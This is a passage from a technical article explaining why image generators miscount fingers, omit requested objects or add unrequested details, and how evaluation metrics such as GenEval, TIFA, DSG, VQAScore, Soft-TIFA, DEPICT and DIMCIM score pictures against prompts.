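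FID was partly right, since broken hands fell from 18.06% to 7.22% and all failures together from 31.01% to 23.21%. More than half of the rise in wrong finger counts came from there being more clear hands. Among clear hands, the rate of wrong counts rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, a difference small enough for errors in the clarity classifier to matter. The safest reading is that FID improved because fewer hands were broken and did not respond to wrong finger counts.

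The correlations fit that reading. Across the six settings of the two fast samplers, FID had a Pearson correlation of 0.998 with the share of broken hands and −0.91 with the share of wrong counts. Adding the single DDPM result left the correlation with broken hands at 0.99 but moved the one with wrong counts to 0.06. For the rendered objects, the correlation between FID and wrong counts was 0.88, and it fell to 0.49 with DDPM. FID therefore can't replace counting the errors directly. With so few settings, one new point can erase a strong correlation, so the −0.91 doesn't mean that a better FID generally brings more counting errors.

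A new kind of training reduced both kinds of error. Fu and colleagues paired each hand photograph with a mask that marks the hand's outline, and trained a model to denoise the photograph and the mask together. With DPM-Solver-2 at 50 steps, this cut counting hallucinations from 15.99% to 9.66%. Broken hands also became rarer, falling from 18.06% to 2.94% with DPM-Solver-1 at 25 steps. (The model with masks also had half as much training again, 120,000 steps instead of 80,000, which may explain part of its advantage in counting.)

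Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the hand photographs, with and without masks. With DPM-Solver-1 at 25 steps, training with masks lowered the rate of wrong finger counts from 33.6% to 28.4%, but FID worsened from 61.51 to 70.65. The share of broken hands rose from 0.6% to 9.5%, which fits the idea that FID responds to broken hands and not to finger counts.

FID also got slightly worse, rising from 16.3 to 16.6, when Sobieski and colleagues' steering reduced faulty hands by more than two thirds. Yet annotators chose the steered model's hands as among the best in 68% of comparisons, compared with 40% for the unsteered model's.

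### From hand photographs to large models

The error rates in these experiments apply only to the models tested. Four groups trained models on nearly the same kind of shape pictures. Fu and colleagues found errors in 0.6% of the generated pictures with DDPM, Aithal and colleagues in about 5%, Sobieski and colleagues in 25.8% and *Score-Control* in 29.5%. Some of the spread comes from different definitions of an error, since *Score-Control* also counts a shape in the wrong column. Differences in training and sampling must account for much of the rest.

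Narrow datasets can rule out some explanations. These models had no prompt to misinterpret, and every training picture followed the rule, yet the models generated pictures that broke it. Wrong counts can therefore occur without messy captions or hidden fingers, although both may well make them more likely in a commercial system.

Broader training doesn't automatically solve the problem. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 without masks, it produced fewer broken hands than the small model (under 1%), but 34% to 36% of its hands had the wrong number of fingers, more than twice the small model's rate. Adding masks lowered the rate of wrong finger counts at 25 and 50 steps but raised it at 100, so the method doesn't yet transfer reliably to a large pretrained model.

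Fu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model, with ten prompts, such as one asking for a single hand from above with five fingers visible. They counted only hands with six or more fingers as hallucinations, because they couldn't check what the training data contained and real photographs often show fewer than five fingers when some are folded or hidden. The model produced clear hands with six and seven fingers. The criterion misses every hand with too few fingers, so any rate based on it is a lower limit.

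Sobieski and colleagues tested SDXL, another large model, and found faulty hands in 77.1% of 64 pictures. They had searched for a prompt that produced such errors, so the figure doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. Their steering method lowered the rate to 53.1%, a much smaller relative improvement than on the narrow hand dataset. No single setting worked for every picture. They suspect that in varied data a high intrinsic dimension can mean either an extra finger or a hand in front of an elaborate background.

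So smoothing is a well-supported cause of errors in small models and a plausible cause in large models, where nobody has access to the true score. It can't be the only cause of miscounting, because autoregressive generators also miscount and have no score to smooth.

### Why the key goes missing

A missing key needs a different explanation, since the picture without it is not impossible. The usual place to look is cross-attention, the mechanism by which many generators feed the prompt into the picture. Each position in the picture has a list of numbers called a query, and each word has a key (no relation to the metal one) and a value. The generator computes

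A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),

where Q holds the queries, K the keys, and d is their length. Each row of A contains one position's weights for all the words, and the generator mixes the words' values in those proportions.

The weights in a row add up to 1, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose the scores before the softmax at a spot under the chair are 3 for "cat", 2 for "chair" and 1 for "key". The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the score for "cat" rises to 4, the weight for "key" falls to 4%, although its own score hasn't changed.

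In 2023, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues built an early remedy, Attend-and-Excite, on this idea. During denoising, it compares the peak attention each requested object receives anywhere in the picture, finds the object with the lowest peak, and adjusts the noisy picture to raise it. *Delta-K* (2026) examined newer generators and found that objects missing from the final picture had received weaker attention from the beginning of sampling. Low attention at the end could result from an object's absence, but that can't explain low attention at the beginning, when no object has formed yet. Attention to the missing objects was also more uneven across the picture, so *Delta-K* argues that weak attention is only part of the problem. It changes the keys before the softmax instead of just increasing the resulting weights.

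*Taming the Tri-Space Tension* (2025) also places the error early in sampling. It reconstructed the sampling paths of 600 faulty pictures from text-to-image models and compared them with the paths of successful pictures for the same prompts. The faulty path split off in 78.3% of cases, on average around step 12 of 50. In the single-number experiment, by contrast, the variation that signalled an error appeared in the last 15 of 1,000 steps. This difference supports treating the two kinds of error separately.

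The generator might also never receive a usable description of the key. *Follow the Flow* (2025) tested this by examining the text encoder separately from the image generator. The encoder had represented most of the neglected items correctly, which suggests that the generator failed to draw them. For the rest, the representation was weak or missing. Betti and colleagues' experiment with different seeds fits the main finding. The encoder gives the same embeddings for every seed, so if they lacked the key altogether, changing the seed shouldn't have helped as often as it did.

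In many current generators, text and image tokens pass through the same layers and influence each other. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the text tokens in these models come to carry information about whether a requested object is missing. So a model can contain evidence of an omission and still finish the picture without the object. The researchers used this signal to correct omissions during generation and tested the method on prompts with two to six objects.

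Prompt truncation is a simpler cause. If a generator relies only on a CLIP encoder, text after the 77-token limit can't influence the picture. No experiment is needed to show this, but it affects only long prompts, and newer generators with language-model encoders usually accept much more text.

Sparse training captions may matter more. If most captions for pictures of cats on chairs leave out the small things on the floor, the generator has few training examples that connect a word late in the prompt to a small object low in the frame. OpenAI tested part of this idea in 2023 while developing DALL·E 3. A model trained mostly on long, machine-written captions matched its prompts better than one trained on the original captions. But the comparison used CLIP scores, which barely change when a key is missing from the image, so it doesn't show how many omissions the longer captions prevented.

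## How do question-based tests check one detail at a time?

Question-based tests break a prompt into atoms and have a judge model check each one against the image. For the picture of the cat without its key, a good test shows which two of the ten atoms are wrong. The methods differ in how they write the questions, what they take from the judge's answers and how they combine the answers into one score. The last choice matters because two kinds of average can rank the same pictures in nearly opposite orders.

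### A detector and a few rules

An object detector can check for an object without any questions. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) does this in up to four steps for 553 prompts generated from templates. The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, two to four copies of an object, a coloured object, two objects in a given position, and two objects in different colours.

1. A detector called Mask2Former outlines every object it recognises and names its class.
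2. A program compares this list with the objects and the number in the prompt.
3. For positions, the program compares the centres of the two objects' boxes.
4. For colours, it cuts out each object, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose the best-fitting colour.

An image scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise:

GenEval = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_N,

where each check c is 1 or 0. The benchmark averages these scores within each task and then across the six tasks.

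CLIP is a surprising choice for the last step, since it is so poor at matching colours to objects. But after the cutting, only one object is left to match. For prompts with two coloured objects, agreement with people was 0.01 when CLIP judged the colours from the whole image and 0.49 when it judged them from the cut-out objects. (The measure is Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People reached 0.65 with one another.)

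GenEval can't check the cat prompt because its detector, Mask2Former, was trained on COCO, whose 80 classes include cats, chairs and vases but not collars or keys. If the detector could detect keys, the picture without one would fail the presence check and score 0. The position rule would still be a problem. Kamath and colleagues point out that a suitcase correctly drawn under a table would probably fail because the two boxes overlap too much, and a key under a chair would probably fail for the same reason.

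Five people judged each of 1,200 images, a third of them photographs retrieved from the web. GenEval's verdict matched theirs 83% of the time, compared with 88% for two people and 80% for CLIPScore with the best cut-off for each task. GenEval's advantage was 22 points on counting, but CLIPScore did slightly better on single objects and single colours. GenEval also reports what went wrong, which let Ghosh and colleagues see that Stable Diffusion 2.1 swapped colours more often than a rival model did. (A later audit found that GenEval's scores had drifted away from people's on newer generators.)

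### Questions from a language model

TIFA, a metric Hu and colleagues built in 2023, draws its questions from the prompt, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of objects. Given 15 worked examples, GPT-3 lists the elements of a prompt and writes two questions about each. For the key, these might be "Is there a key?", with the choices yes and no, and "What is under the chair?", with the choices key, ball, shoe and book. A second language model answers each question from the prompt alone, and the program drops the question if its answer differs from GPT-3's. People judged only 7 of 1,000 remaining questions unreasonable.

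A vision-language model then answers the questions from the image. If aᵢ is the expected answer to question i and âᵢ is the judge's answer, the score is the share that match:

TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ].

With one yes-or-no question per atom, the picture without the key scores 8/10, or 0.8. Multiple-choice questions can raise this slightly because the judge has to pick one of the listed objects, whereas Hu and colleagues gave people answering the same kind of question the extra option "None of the above". If nothing is under the chair and the judge guesses among four objects, it will pick the key a quarter of the time. With two questions per atom, and the judge guessing on both multiple-choice questions about the key, the expected score is 16.5/20, or 0.825.

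TIFA's rank correlation with people's ratings (Spearman's ρ) was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore, on the same 800 images as the caption-based metrics. The best of five judges, mPLUG, agreed with people on 84.5% of questions. More accurate judges produced TIFA scores that correlated better with the ratings, so the method should improve as judges do.

VQ², another method from 2023, also turns the prompt into questions and averages the results, but it uses the judge's probabilities, while TIFA marks each answer right or wrong.

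### Questions that depend on other questions

"Is the key under the chair?" presupposes that there is a key. A judge that accepts that premise may answer "yes" when there is no key, raising the score from, for example, 8/10 to 9/10. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (DSG, 2023) avoids this by recording which questions depend on which. The question about the key's position depends on "Is there a key?" and "Is there a chair?", and if the answer to either is "no", the program skips it.

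If skipped questions count as failed, the score is

DSG = (1/N) Σ vᵢ × 1[âᵢ = yes],

where vᵢ is 1 if every question that question i depends on got a "yes", and 0 otherwise. The picture without the key again scores 8/10. Leaving the skipped question out of the average would give 8/9, or 0.89, which is too generous to a picture with two atoms wrong. Hu and colleagues' instructions to their human raters follow the stricter rule, under which a missing object takes its attributes and relations with it.

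Under this rule, an object's weight depends on how much the prompt says about it. A missing chair fails four atoms (the chair, its colour, the cat on it and the key under it), which lowers the score to 0.6. A missing collar gives 0.7 and a missing key 0.8. The key carries the smallest penalty even if it is the object the user cares about most.

DSG's questions come from a list of objects, attributes and relations that a language model extracts from the prompt, and this step can lose information. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction with a recent model in *DEPICT*, which compares such metrics and proposes a new one. For captions such as "a kitchen with no people", the model extracted nothing 47% of the time. For 13% of Winoground's pairs of reordered captions, the extraction led to identical questions, so even a perfect judge could not tell the two captions apart.

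### One question about the whole prompt

VQAScore skips the splitting and puts the entire prompt into one question:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this image show {prompt}?").

A vision-language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a "Yes" with a probability of 0.6 scores lower than one at 0.99.

The right answer for the picture without the key is "No", so a perfect judge would score it near 0, which agrees with prompt-level accuracy. A real judge that recognises the cat, the collar and the chair might give it 0.4, and that score wouldn't show which atom had lowered it. But a single question keeps the sentence intact and is quick to answer. On the same hardware, Ramos and colleagues measured 0.10 seconds per image for VQAScore and 0.38 for DSG.

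Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced with GenEval 2 in December 2025, reads probabilities too, but for one atom at a time. Since GenEval 2 builds its prompts from templates, a program knows every atom in advance and can write one question for each without a language model. If pᵢ is the probability that the judge gives to the expected answer for atom i, the two versions of the score are

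Soft-TIFA AM = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

Soft-TIFA GM = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates atom-level accuracy. The geometric mean (GM) is meant to track prompt-level accuracy, because one very low probability pulls down the product. In Kamath and colleagues' example, the prompt is "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", and the picture has the wrong number of both. The judge assigns a probability of less than one in ten million to each of the two counts and about 0.99 to each of the other five atoms, so the arithmetic mean is 0.71 and the geometric mean is 0.01.

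### Ranking the same four pictures

With right-or-wrong answers, the picture without the key has an arithmetic mean of 0.8, a geometric mean of 0 and an all-or-nothing score of 0. Probabilities give less clear-cut results. In the invented examples below, a picture passes the all-or-nothing rule only if every atom has a probability above 0.5.

| Picture | Probabilities for the ten atoms | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | All or nothing |
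| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collar blue instead of red | nine at 0.99, one at 0.000001 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Key present but half hidden in shadow | eight at 0.99, two at 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Key missing | eight at 0.99, two at 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0 |
| All ten atoms right, dim picture | ten at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the picture with the blue collar first and the dim but correct picture last. The geometric mean ranks the two correct pictures above the two faulty ones. The all-or-nothing rule accepts the dim picture but wrongly rejects the one with the shadowed key, because the judge gave the key a score just below one half.

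The geometric mean won't always work this well with real judges, because it is very sensitive to the exact size of small probabilities. If the judge gives the missing key's two atoms a probability of 0.01 each, the picture scores 0.39. If it gives them one in a hundred million each, the picture scores 0.025, even though both are confident answers of "no".

A failed picture also keeps part of its score, which raises the average. For all eight generators that Kamath and colleagues tested, the average geometric mean was 3 to 14 points above the share of pictures that people accepted. The geometric mean is therefore better for ranking pictures than for estimating how many are fully correct. The arithmetic mean was within 2 points of human atom-level accuracy for six of the eight generators.

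Kamath and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, which here is the probability that a picture people accept scores higher than one they reject. They included pictures generated from both original and rewritten prompts, and scored every picture against the original prompt.

| Judge model | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA AM | Soft-TIFA GM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.6% | 92.4% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
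| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0% | 88.1% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 89.8% | 87.0% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 90.6% |

Soft-TIFA GM ranks first with all three Qwen judges, but VQAScore ranks first with GPT-4o. Even with Qwen3-VL, Soft-TIFA GM beats VQAScore by only 0.7 points for pictures made from the original prompts (94.2% against 93.5%) and 3.9 points for pictures made from rewritten prompts.

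All these figures look more impressive than they should, because short prompts are much easier to satisfy than long ones. People accepted 58% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures for three-atom prompts and 4% for ten-atom prompts. Ranking that model's pictures only by the number of atoms in the prompt would give an AUROC of about 75%, so a fair baseline for judging the picture itself is well above 50%.

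### Looking at one region

A judge that sees the whole picture can still credit one object with another's colour. Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-FineEval*, split the image as well as the prompt. An object detector draws a box around each object, and a program merges the boxes in pairs to cover possible relations. GPT-4 writes questions about single objects, about relations and about the whole scene. The judge tries each object question on every object box and each relation question on every merged box, and the highest probability of "yes" counts:

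score(q) = max over boxes b of P("Yes" | q, b).

The final score is

½ × [½ × (mean object score + mean relation score) + mean whole-image score].

Suppose the judge answers the cat prompt's seven object questions and three relation questions correctly. The picture without the key then scores (6/7 + 2/3)/2, or 0.76, for its parts. If the judge also correctly answers "no" to the only whole-image question, the final score is 0.38.

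Taking the highest value makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly finds a key in 5% of boxes, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly find one in at least one of five boxes 23% of the time. A real key may also get no box of its own if the detector doesn't recognise keys.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the metric on T2I-CompBench, a set of prompts about colours, shapes, textures and relations. Averaged over six generators and all the categories, its Spearman correlation with people's ratings was 0.54, compared with 0.35 for TIFA. The gain was clearest for shapes, at 0.54 compared with 0.42 for the next-best metric. For spatial relations, a detector with fixed rules did better (0.50 compared with 0.45), so matching regions to questions doesn't reliably determine where an object is.

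### Judges trained on atoms

The judges so far are general-purpose models not trained for this task. For *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) collected labels to train a specialized judge. They generated 40,000 images with 20 diffusion models. At least three people then marked each element of the prompt as present or not and rated the overall match between image and prompt. In most categories, about half the elements were wrong, so a judge that guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

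FGA-BLIP2, a trained evaluation model, takes an image and its prompt and outputs one score for the whole prompt and one for each element. Training gives more weight to prompts whose images differ widely in quality, because the model could otherwise learn to predict low scores for difficult prompts without using the image.

Han and colleagues also propose a method without training, PN-VQA, for judges that tend to say "yes". It asks whether the answer to a question is "yes", then whether it is "no". If P_T and P_F are the probabilities that the judge agrees with the right and the wrong answer, the atom's score is

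(P_T + 1 − P_F) / 2.

A judge that agrees with both, at 0.9 and 0.8, gives the atom only 0.55.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *REVEALER*, trained a judge that draws a box around the element, writes a short explanation and then gives a score between 0 and 1. They trained it first on 5,000 worked examples, then with reinforcement learning on about 20,000 cases that the model got at least partly wrong. The rewards depend on the output format, the position of the boxes and the accuracy of the scores.

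| Method | Judge | Atoms judged correctly on EvalMuse-40K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TIFA | Qwen2-VL | 64.5% |
| VQ² | Qwen2-VL | 67.9% |
| PN-VQA | Qwen2-VL | 68.2% |
| FGA-BLIP2 | BLIP-2, trained | 76.8% |
| VQ² | Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.9% |
| TIFA | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% |
| REVEALER's three stages, no training | Gemini 3 Pro with a detector | 83.4% |
| REVEALER | Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 85.3% |

A newer judge improved TIFA by almost 17 points, more than any change of method did when the judge stayed the same. Training still helps, as the trained REVEALER beat Gemini 3 Pro with a much smaller model, although it had learned from images and labels in the same collection as the test. On GenAI-Bench, which it hadn't trained on, it beat TIFA with Gemini 3 Pro by 2.9 points (86.8% against 83.9%).

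A judge that starts by drawing a box has nothing to draw it around when a key is missing from the picture. Shi and colleagues therefore let REVEALER leave the list of boxes empty and judge from the whole picture. In a test on 2,000 images, it was right about 89.6% of atoms when its boxes were accurate, 81.2% when it drew none and 76.3% when they were badly placed.

Even perfect answers about atoms wouldn't fully predict how people rate a picture. When Han and colleagues averaged the human labels for each picture's elements, the averages had a Spearman correlation of only 0.73 with human ratings of the whole picture. People evidently give some atoms more weight than others, which an equal-weight average can't reflect.

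### When the right answer is "no"

Suppose the cat prompt ended with "and there is no dog". A language model would probably write the question "Is there a dog?", and a judge looking at a correct picture would answer "no". As Ramos and colleagues describe them, DSG and Soft-TIFA treat "yes" as the right answer to every such question. The correct picture therefore loses a point, and a picture with a dog gains one.

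DEPICT replaces the fixed "yes" with a second answer. The judge answers each question once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and the score for the question is the probability that the two answers agree:

aᵢ = tᵢvᵢ + t̄ᵢv̄ᵢ.

Here vᵢ and v̄ᵢ are the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the image, and tᵢ and t̄ᵢ are those from the prompt. If the judge gives "no" a probability of 0.98 from the prompt and 0.97 from the image, and the rest goes to "yes", the dog question scores 0.95. Under the fixed-"yes" rule, it would score 0.03.

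Each question also gets a weight wᵢ = |tᵢ − t̄ᵢ|, so questions that the prompt doesn't settle have little effect on the score. The final score is the mean of VQAScore and the weighted average of the aᵢ. For the picture without the key, the weighted average is about 0.79, as with Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean. If VQAScore's question about the whole prompt gets 0.05, the final score is (0.79 + 0.05)/2 = 0.42.

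Ramos and colleagues ran four methods with the same judge, Qwen3.5-27B. The first three columns give Spearman correlations with human ratings. The last column gives accuracy on NegBench, where the task is to pick the right caption out of four for each photograph. Many of the captions contain negations, and guessing gets 25%.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | NegBench accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
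| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA AM | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 84.7% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 86.9% |

With the same questions, the agreement rule alone raised Soft-TIFA's result on NegBench from 19.1% to 88.3%. VQAScore didn't have Soft-TIFA's problem because its one question includes the word "no". DEPICT's lead over the next-best method was larger than chance would explain on GenAI-Bench and NegBench, but not on the other two benchmarks.

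VQAScore correlates with human judgments much better than Soft-TIFA does on GenAI-Bench, the reverse of the result on GenEval 2. Negation explains much of the difference, since GenEval 2's templates contain none. On GenAI-Bench prompts with a negation, the correlation was 0.06 for Soft-TIFA and 0.53 for VQAScore. On prompts without negations, comparisons, counts or similar demands, the two were close, at 0.66 and 0.69. Ramos and colleagues also tested only the arithmetic version of Soft-TIFA, using questions from a language model instead of the templates.

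DEPICT uses the same model for both answers, so a bias that affects both can be counted as agreement between the prompt and the picture. For example, a model that strongly associates chairs with cushions might infer a cushion from the prompt and then report one in the picture even if there is none.

### How people give their answers

The human labels depend on how researchers ask for them. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 judgments of four generators in four ways: a rating from 1 to 5, marks on individual words of the prompt, answers to DSG-style questions, and a choice between two images. On one of their two prompt sets, Google's Muse did better than Google's Imagen on the word marks, Imagen did better in the direct comparison, and the ratings and question answers showed no significant difference.

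A metric that agrees with one kind of label may therefore agree less with another. Wiles and colleagues tested their own question-based metric, also called Gecko, against all four. Like Soft-TIFA, it uses probabilities. On average, it was 22% better than earlier question-based metrics at scoring single images and 40.5% better at choosing between two images.

### Everything the prompt leaves out

No atom covers a vase, so adding a vase to a picture that gets all ten atoms right hardly changes these scores. The correct answer to VQAScore's question is still "yes", because the picture shows everything in the prompt. FGA-BLIP2 and REVEALER score only the elements of the prompt, and DEPICT instructs the language model to cover everything in the description, which doesn't include the vase.

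Two of the methods may even detect the vase without counting it as an error. Mask2Former has a class for vases, but GenEval's rules cover only requested objects. T2I-FineEval may draw a box around the vase, but it uses the boxes only to answer questions about the prompt.

Extra copies of a requested object lower the score only if the prompt gives a number. An image of four pigs fails the prompt "three pigs", but Kamath and colleagues don't count "a" as an atom, so an image of two grey cats would pass the prompt "a grey cat". A cat with five legs would also pass, unless the prompt specified four.

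## How can a test find details that nobody asked for?

Questions drawn from the cat prompt don't cover the added vase, and some judge models have instructions that would allow it. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) use Google's Gemini to discard training images that don't match their prompts. They instruct it to accept minor differences in styling, framing or "non-named visual choices", which would probably include a vase on the floor.

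Every picture has to show details that its prompt leaves open, such as the shape of a chair's legs, so a tester needs some reason besides a detail's absence from the prompt to call it wrong. The prompt may forbid the detail, the detail may be impossible or false, or the model may add it to nearly every picture.

### Listing what the picture contains

Qin and colleagues' method starts from the picture and builds a scene graph, a list of its objects, attributes and relations.

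1. GroundedSAM, an object detector that isn't limited to a fixed list of classes, finds all the prominent objects.
2. BLIP-2 answers questions about the colour, shape and texture of each cut-out object.
3. The positions of the boxes give the spatial relations, and BLIP-2 names other relations from pairs of cut-outs.
4. A language model answers questions about the prompt from the graph alone, and a program records each wrong answer as an attribute, relation or object error.

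The vase would appear in the graph as an object that the prompt doesn't mention. Qin and colleagues call this an extraneous object.

The evaluation used 12,000 images that three Stable Diffusion models generated from 1,000 prompts. For missing objects, the method's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on the language model. For extraneous objects, it was between 0.33 and 0.45. If precision and recall were both 0.45, 55% of the method's warnings about extraneous objects would be false, and it would miss 55% of the extraneous objects.

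Some of those errors come from the detector, which tends to treat important objects in landscapes as background. Newer detectors should make fewer of these errors, but Qin and colleagues' raters also disagreed about which extra objects were unnecessary, and better detection can't resolve that.

Their rating scale also gives extra objects little weight. A perfect picture gets 7 points, and one whose only fault is an object the prompt didn't mention gets 6. One or two missing objects or wrong relations lower the rating to 3, so the picture without the key gets a 3 with or without the vase. Extra copies of a requested object, such as a second grey cat, don't affect the rating.

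### Forbidding the vase

If the prompt ended with "and there is no vase", the vase would become an eleventh atom with a definite right answer. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a test of how varied a generator's pictures are, includes a few requests of this kind. It tested four models on beds "without pillows" and "without blanket". All four scored low, and the sample pictures show the excluded bedding.

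The scores alone would be weaker evidence than the pictures, because they depend on a judge that must also interpret "without" correctly. *DIMCIM* uses a modified form of VQAScore. In Ramos and colleagues' comparison, VQAScore was less reliable on prompts with a negation, even with a much newer judge.

A ban also changes what the test measures. Mentioning a vase can lead a model to draw one, as in Huang and colleagues' examples of over-realization, so the failure rate under a ban doesn't show how often a vase appears when the prompt doesn't mention one. The tester also has to guess which objects to forbid, which is easier for pillows on a bed than for a vase beside a cat.

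### Malformed hands and bodies

A cat with five legs is wrong under almost any prompt, so a detector can look for one without using the prompt. Fu and colleagues' fingertip counter works this way. In ordinary scenes, extra parts are more reliable evidence of an error than missing ones, since a missing part may be hidden behind an object. Still, two overlapping hands may look like a single hand with seven fingers.

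General-purpose judges can also check for structural faults. In the ByteDance system that Chen, Deng and colleagues describe, a Gemini judge scores each picture separately for agreement with the prompt, structure and appearance. The instructions for appearance list faults such as waxy skin and strange halos. Chen and colleagues found that the judge's errors, together with the randomness of generation, led to both false acceptances and false rejections. They therefore set a strict threshold and use the scores only to choose training examples, which is sensible because discarding good pictures does little harm there. Anyone using the scores to estimate how often a model draws bad hands would need to correct for both kinds of error. Neither kind of detector would flag an unrequested object, such as a vase, if it was drawn well.

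### Habits that show only across many pictures

If a prompt leaves the chair's colour open and a model draws a brown chair for every seed, the model has a default. *DIMCIM* measures such defaults with two kinds of prompt. A coarse prompt, such as "A table in a living room", leaves the attribute open, and a dense prompt, such as "A metal table in a living room", specifies it. For each image i and attribute a, a judge gives the probability s(i, a) that the image shows, for example, a metal table. The score for an attribute under prompt p is

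S(p, a) = mean of s(i, a) − mean of s(i, a′),

where a′ covers the other attributes of the same type. The two summary measures are

Does-It = 1 − mean of |S(p, a)| over coarse prompts

Can-It = mean of S(p, a) over dense prompts that request a.

Suppose a chair can be one of four colours, and the judge's average probability is 0.9 for brown and 0.1 for each of the others. Brown then scores 0.8 and the others about −0.27 each. The mean of the absolute values is 0.4, so Does-It is 0.6. Does-It would be 1 if all four colours were equally common.

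Teotia and colleagues applied this to 30 kinds of everyday object with 494 attributes. By default, the models drew passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds, though some could draw military planes, glass tables and flying birds on request. Conversely, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't specify the wing position, but struggled to do so when asked.

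Larger models tended to follow requests better and vary less by default, but the four models also differed in design and training data. A cleaner comparison changed only one model's guidance strength, a setting that controls how closely the model follows its prompt. Raising guidance strength from 2.0 to 7.5 increased Can-It from 0.261 to 0.315 and lowered Does-It from 0.839 to 0.802. Following instructions more closely can therefore make unrequested details more uniform.

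The defaults probably come largely from the training pictures. For a model trained on a known public collection, the attribute scores of the training images and the generated images correlated at 0.85. The same judge scored both sets, so any bias it had towards, say, wooden tables would have raised the correlation. Does-It also treats equal shares as the ideal, so a model loses points for drawing mostly passenger planes even if most real planes carry passengers. The measure therefore isn't an error rate.

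Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, avoid choosing an ideal by comparing a model with a faster version meant to replace it. A vision-language model labels the main colour of the object in each picture, and the distance between the two models is

TV = ½ Σ_k |P_slow(k) − P_fast(k)|,

where P(k) is the share of pictures with colour k. If the slow model draws 50% brown, 30% grey and 20% blue chairs, and the fast one 70%, 10% and 20%, the distance is 0.2. A fifth of the pictures would have to change colour for the two to match.

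Chance alone produces a large distance between small samples. In simulations with 64 pictures per model, the distance between two samples from identical distributions averaged 0.197. Yin and colleagues therefore subtract the distance expected between two samples of the slow model's own pictures, which cuts the average error to 0.008.

The comparison covered 14 pairs of models, 48 objects and four prompt templates, with 64 pictures from each model for every combination. The corrected distance ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. Two of the fast models drew fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones, while a fast version of FLUX did the reverse. Ranking six of the pairs by human labels for 1,000 images gave the same order. Changes in CLIP score explained only about 5% of the variation between objects, so a developer who checked only that the CLIP score held steady could easily miss the colour shift.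 Specifying the colour in the prompt removed 74% to 90% of the shift in the five pairs tested.

Training can also teach a generator to add details that nobody asked for. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, studied generators that learn from a critic, a vision-language model that inspects a faulty picture and rewrites the prompt. If the prompt asks for four brown monkeys and the picture shows three, the critic might describe four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. The generator then learns from the log and the sunset as well as from the correction.

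To measure this, Li and colleagues told the critic to put warm sunset light, cold light or a vintage film look into every rewrite. After training, a second vision-language model checked how many pictures had the style, which the test prompts didn't request. With two common training methods, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures with sunset light rose from 2.2% to more than 80%.

Question-based scores did little to reveal the unrequested sunset light. Li and colleagues point out that Soft-TIFA doesn't penalize unrequested lighting. For Qwen-Image-2512, one of the methods raised Soft-TIFA's geometric mean from 31.8 to 37.6 points, even though at least 82% of the resulting pictures had sunset light. The same method reached 44.5 with an ordinary critic, so the habit did lower the score, but a developer who saw only the rise from 31.8 to 37.6 would have seen an improvement.

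The sunset instruction was artificial, but even without it, the critic added an unrequested setting or lighting to between 59% and 74% of its rewrites. In one training run, warm light in 4.5% of the rewrites led to sunset light in 25.9% of the pictures. To prevent this, Li and colleagues have the critic write one description with a gap in it. They fill the gap once with the requested detail ("four") and once with what the picture showed ("three"), and train the generator only on the difference. The sunset is in both versions, so it cancels out. With this method, the share of sunset pictures stayed between 1.2% and 2.4% in all three generators tested.

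All three tests check only for attributes chosen in advance, so none would detect the vase. But a tester who had already noticed one could generate images from the cat prompt with 64 different seeds and count how many contain a vase. Finding one in two of the 64 images would suggest that the model adds a vase occasionally, while finding one in 50 of them would suggest that it does so by default.

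### Facts that the prompt implies

Some details that a prompt doesn't state can still be right or wrong, such as the number of hydrogen atoms in a methane molecule. I-HallA, Lim and colleagues' test of factual errors, bases its questions on such facts.

Ten graduate students collected 200 prompts, mostly figure captions from three science and two history textbooks, and the matching figures. For each prompt, they generated ten pictures with each of five models and chose the picture from each model with the most obvious factual error. GPT-4o then examined the textbook figure and DALL·E 3's faulty picture and explained what made each right or wrong. The students corrected these explanations, had GPT-4o turn them into five multiple-choice questions per prompt, and reviewed the questions.

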